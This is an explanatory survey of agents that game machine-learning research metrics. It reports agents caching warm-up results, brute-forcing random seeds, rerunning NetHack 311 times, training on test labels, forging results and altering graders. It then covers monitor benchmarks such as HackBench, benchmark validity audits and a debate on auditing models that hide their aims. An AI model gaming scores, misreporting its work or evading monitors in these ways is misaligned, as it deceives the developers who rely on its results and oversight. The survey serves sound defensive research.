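Suppose that an agent trains a small language model and keeps any change that lowers its validation loss. The developer also measures loss on a guard set of newer text that the agent never sees. The numbers are invented:

| Change | Validation loss | Guard loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting script | 3.30 | 3.32 |
| Better learning rate | 3.24 | 3.26 |
| Smaller batches | 3.20 | 3.22 |
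| Add a file of web text to the training data | 3.02 | 3.22 |
| Repeat that file ten times | 2.74 | 3.32 |

The new file happens to contain a fifth of the validation text. The model partly memorises that text, so its loss on it falls from 3.20 to 2.30 but stays at 3.20 on the rest. The average is therefore 0.2 × 2.30 + 0.8 × 3.20 = 3.02. After ten repeats, the loss on the memorised text is 0.50 and the average is 2.74, even though the model predicts everything else worse, at 3.30.

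A loop that used only validation loss would accept all four changes, and the two worthless ones would appear to help most. A rule that the guard loss must not rise would reject the last change but still accept the one before it. To reject both, the developer has to require the guard loss to fall as well. The guard set then influences which changes are kept, so the agent can slowly overfit to it too.

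Bertran and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result.

They also found a way to detect overfitting without comparing the two results. A fresh agent tried to reproduce each result from the training data and a description of the method in at most 128 tokens, without validation data. It fell clearly short of the original result at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only six of the other 64. Each check requires another training run and would probably miss a shortcut that is easy to describe, such as "assume that causes come first", because the fresh agent could use it too.

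A second metric can also protect something the main score leaves out. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) has agents speed up the training of an image classifier, and rejects any version that misses a minimum accuracy. The project on invented associations in *automated alignment runs are hard to study* likewise set a minimum for the model's coherence. The geometric mean that Chen and colleagues used serves a similar purpose without a strict cutoff.

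Every extra metric takes computing time and can reject good work by chance. If a harmless change has an independent 5% chance of failing each of ten checks, it fails at least one 40% of the time. Looser limits reject less good work but miss more damage. For example, the loose limits in Chen and colleagues' checks on general ability could miss a drop of ten points.

### Use fresh test items and new random seeds

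Fresh test items stop an agent from reusing stored answers. In a speed test that Shao and colleagues examined, the scorer ran a program on some inputs to warm it up, then timed it on the same inputs. An agent saved the results during the warm-up, so the timed run only looked them up and took about 0.009 milliseconds. New inputs for the timed run would have prevented this.

New items don't help if the agent can predict them. Another task simulated repeated choices between options with uncertain rewards, and a random seed determined the whole simulation. An agent tried about 200,000 seeds until one matched the first round. It could then calculate the best choice in every later round, and it scored a perfect 1.0, compared with about 0.4 for a legitimate method. Shao and colleagues recommend drawing seeds from a source that the agent can't search. They also warn that a benchmark can keep the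 same leak even after its items are replaced. New items may also differ in difficulty, which makes results from different months harder to compare.

If the developer chooses the seeds and averages the results, repeated runs reduce the effect of luck on a score, but they don't fix scoring bugs. In another case from EdgeBench, an agent playing the computer game NetHack removed the fixed seed and made 311 attempts to get an unusually good game. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 311 attempts is on average about 2.9 above the true mean. The average of 40 runs on new seeds would typically be within 0.16 of the true mean.

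That precision takes 40 times as much computing as a single run. Developers can avoid most of the extra computing by repeating runs only for changes that look promising, as METR did with the speedrun.

### Ask the agent to review its own gains

Telling agents to check their own work is the easiest remedy and the least reliable. Prasad and colleagues told agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid and justify the label before submitting their work. Agents cheated in 40 of 71 runs with this instruction (56.3%) and in 35 of 63 without it (55.6%). With samples this small, the instruction could still have raised or lowered the true rate of cheating by up to about 17 percentage points.

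Logging had looked more promising in a pilot experiment. Prasad and colleagues removed PostTrainBench's rules against specific kinds of cheating, and Claude cheated in two of three runs. When they added only an instruction to log each experiment, it cheated in none of three. BAITBENCH required logging in every run, but cheating was still common. Reviews also had mixed effects in Weco AI's earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*.

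Self-review may work better against honest mistakes than against cheating. In BAITBENCH, most of the agents that cheated had already identified the shortcut in their notes, so asking them to look for problems revealed little new.

### Can another model find the cheating?

A developer can have a separate model, called a monitor, read the log of a run to look for hacks. Li and colleagues built HackBench to measure how well this works, using 169 logs of agents working on 13 machine-learning research tasks. Every log contains at least one hack, and the monitor has to identify the exact commands involved.

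Only 41 of the logs contain hacks that agents carried out on their own. Natural examples were too rare and too similar, so Li and colleagues had the model GLM-5.2 insert hacks into 128 honest logs. The model also edited later outputs to match, since a forged result has to reappear whenever the agent reads the file again. Two other models audited each inserted hack, and people decided the cases where the two disagreed.

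The hacks include forging results, altering graders, training on test labels and leaving out bad results. In one hack, a program for running a language model returned meaningless tokens during a speed test, which raised its measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens a second. The median log has over a million characters and 264 commands, of which only one is part of a hack.

*Precision* is the share of flagged commands that really were part of a hack, and *recall* is the share of hacking commands that the monitor found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If a log has one hacking command and the monitor flags that command and one innocent one, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. These are averages over all the logs:

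| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7% | 54.6% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 57.9% | 50.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7% | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

A monitor that flags the wrong command may still be right that the run contains cheating, so these scores may understate how well models detect cheating in general. However, Li and colleagues found the natural hacks by screening logs with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the benchmark leaves out any hack it missed. They also didn't test Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, the leading models at the time.

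HackBench has no logs of honest runs, so it can't measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag one. This error rate matters a great deal when cheating is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs contain cheating, and a monitor catches 70% of those but also flags 10% of honest runs. It would flag 35 cheating runs and 95 honest ones, so only 27% of the flagged runs would contain cheating.

Shortcuts should be easier to catch if evaluators also record events outside the agent's log, such as what the scorer received. Zheng and colleagues' system does this and was 96% accurate at telling whether an agent had used an available shortcut, while a detector that read only the log was 36% accurate.

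### Do agent benchmarks measure the ability they name?

Shao and colleagues call a benchmark's protocol valid if an agent can't earn the score without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The protocol includes everything the agent can see or change, as well as the scoring. They audit existing benchmarks with HackDetect, a tool that has a language model check whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether this made the score misleading.

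They examined 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks and sorted the shortcuts by where they came from. The last column covers the 352 runs with misleading scores in the audits that had complete records:

| Source of the shortcut | Example | Repair | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published answers | The agent finds the paper or code fix behind the task | Hide the task's origin | 303 |
| Hidden files or settings | The agent can read the test labels | Store them separately | 36 |
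| Predictable task generator | Causes always come before effects | Vary or shuffle the data | 7 |
| Scoring process | An empty file gets full marks | Check submissions and reset the scorer | 6 |
| Feedback | Repeated scores reveal the answers | Return less detail | 0 |

Nearly all the published-answer cases come from Frontier Science, a set of scientific research tasks from OpenAI. HackDetect found a flaw in 331 of 494 passing runs on these tasks (67.0%), mostly because agents located the source paper and copied its solution. Across all benchmarks, 18% of runs had a flaw, or 5% without Frontier Science. Even the 5% isn't a typical rate, because for five of the benchmarks Shao and colleagues audited only runs that already looked suspicious.

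AutoLab has a similar figure, 24 of 36 tasks, but it counts tasks with a weakness that an agent could exploit, and agents often didn't. In one task, the expected results were in a folder the agent could read, but the agent wrote a genuine program and never opened the results.

Shao and colleagues could compare scores with and without a shortcut in only five cases. There, the shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five cases are too few to estimate the average effect, but they show how much a flaw can inflate a score. The largest increase came from an agent that read a book chapter, stopped without writing the summary it had been asked for, and received full marks. No agent had tried to cheat, and only fixing the scorer would help.

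The tool was fairly accurate. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, it found 29 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of the 12 genuine ones. But whether copying is a flaw depends on which ability the score is meant to measure. A scientist would want an assistant to find a published answer, so the same run could be good evidence of research skill but poor evidence of original reasoning.

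### Should alignment auditing become a field of rising numbers?

*Alignment auditing* means investigating a model for hidden goals or harmful tendencies. The field has no agreed measure of progress, and in August 2025 its researchers argued over whether it should have one.

*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes that researchers train test models with known problems and let an AI agent audit them. A new tool would count as progress if it helped the agent find the problems more often. For example, a tool that compares two versions of a model might help an agent discover that training on insecure code had made one of them broadly misaligned.

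Marks argues that a shared measure would let researchers compare tools, abandon weak ideas sooner and rely less on the opinions of a few leading figures. Newcomers would also know what to work on. A human auditor who has learned the answer can't take such a test again, but agents can repeat it because they can start each audit with no memory of the last one.

Later work supports the claim that shared metrics allow automation. Chen and colleagues could set agents to work on ten alignment failures because public benchmarks for them already existed. Anthropic concluded from the weak-to-strong study that automated research is already practical on problems with gradable outcomes, even though the agents cheated in unexpected ways.

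The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Marks that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", because they lead people astray. In Ngo's view, great advances come from new ways of understanding a problem, which nobody can score with the old metrics. Before Darwin, listing the problems that evolution would solve would have been about as hard as coming up with the theory. Ngo wants junior researchers to learn to judge research for themselves, and thinks it's right for them to feel unsure what to work on while the field is so confusing.

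Marks agrees that a bad metric is worse than none, but denies proposing metrics in general. Marks's strongest point is a challenge to explain what is wrong with this particular metric. Marks adds that a real insight should let people solve a problem that nobody else can, as physicists did with the atomic bomb in 1945. Ngo's best answer is that a shared metric has to be chosen before the insight, when such problems are much harder to choose.

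Ryan Greenblatt was broadly supportive but worried that the test models would be too unlike the dangerous cases. Current models are bad at hiding secret aims, so simple questioning often exposes them, and Greenblatt doesn't expect this to work on the systems that matter most. Fabien Roger expects most tools to work either almost always or almost never on a given test model, so a rise in the average from 50% to 60% may mean little. A tool that completely solves two of ten test models would raise the average as much as one that helps by 20 points on all ten. Reporting the result for each test model would show the difference.

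Both concerns depend on the supply of good test models, which Marks agrees is the hard part. When Marks wrote the post, there was only one good environment for open-ended audits, so the team had to develop and test its agents on the same model. That model had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build, although Marks thought another would take 1.5 to 3 months.

Marks also suggests auditing released models whose faults people discovered later, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users. These faults arose naturally, so the audits would help show whether success on artificial test models carries over to real ones. But people eventually noticed these faults, and Greenblatt is concerned about models that hide theirs well.
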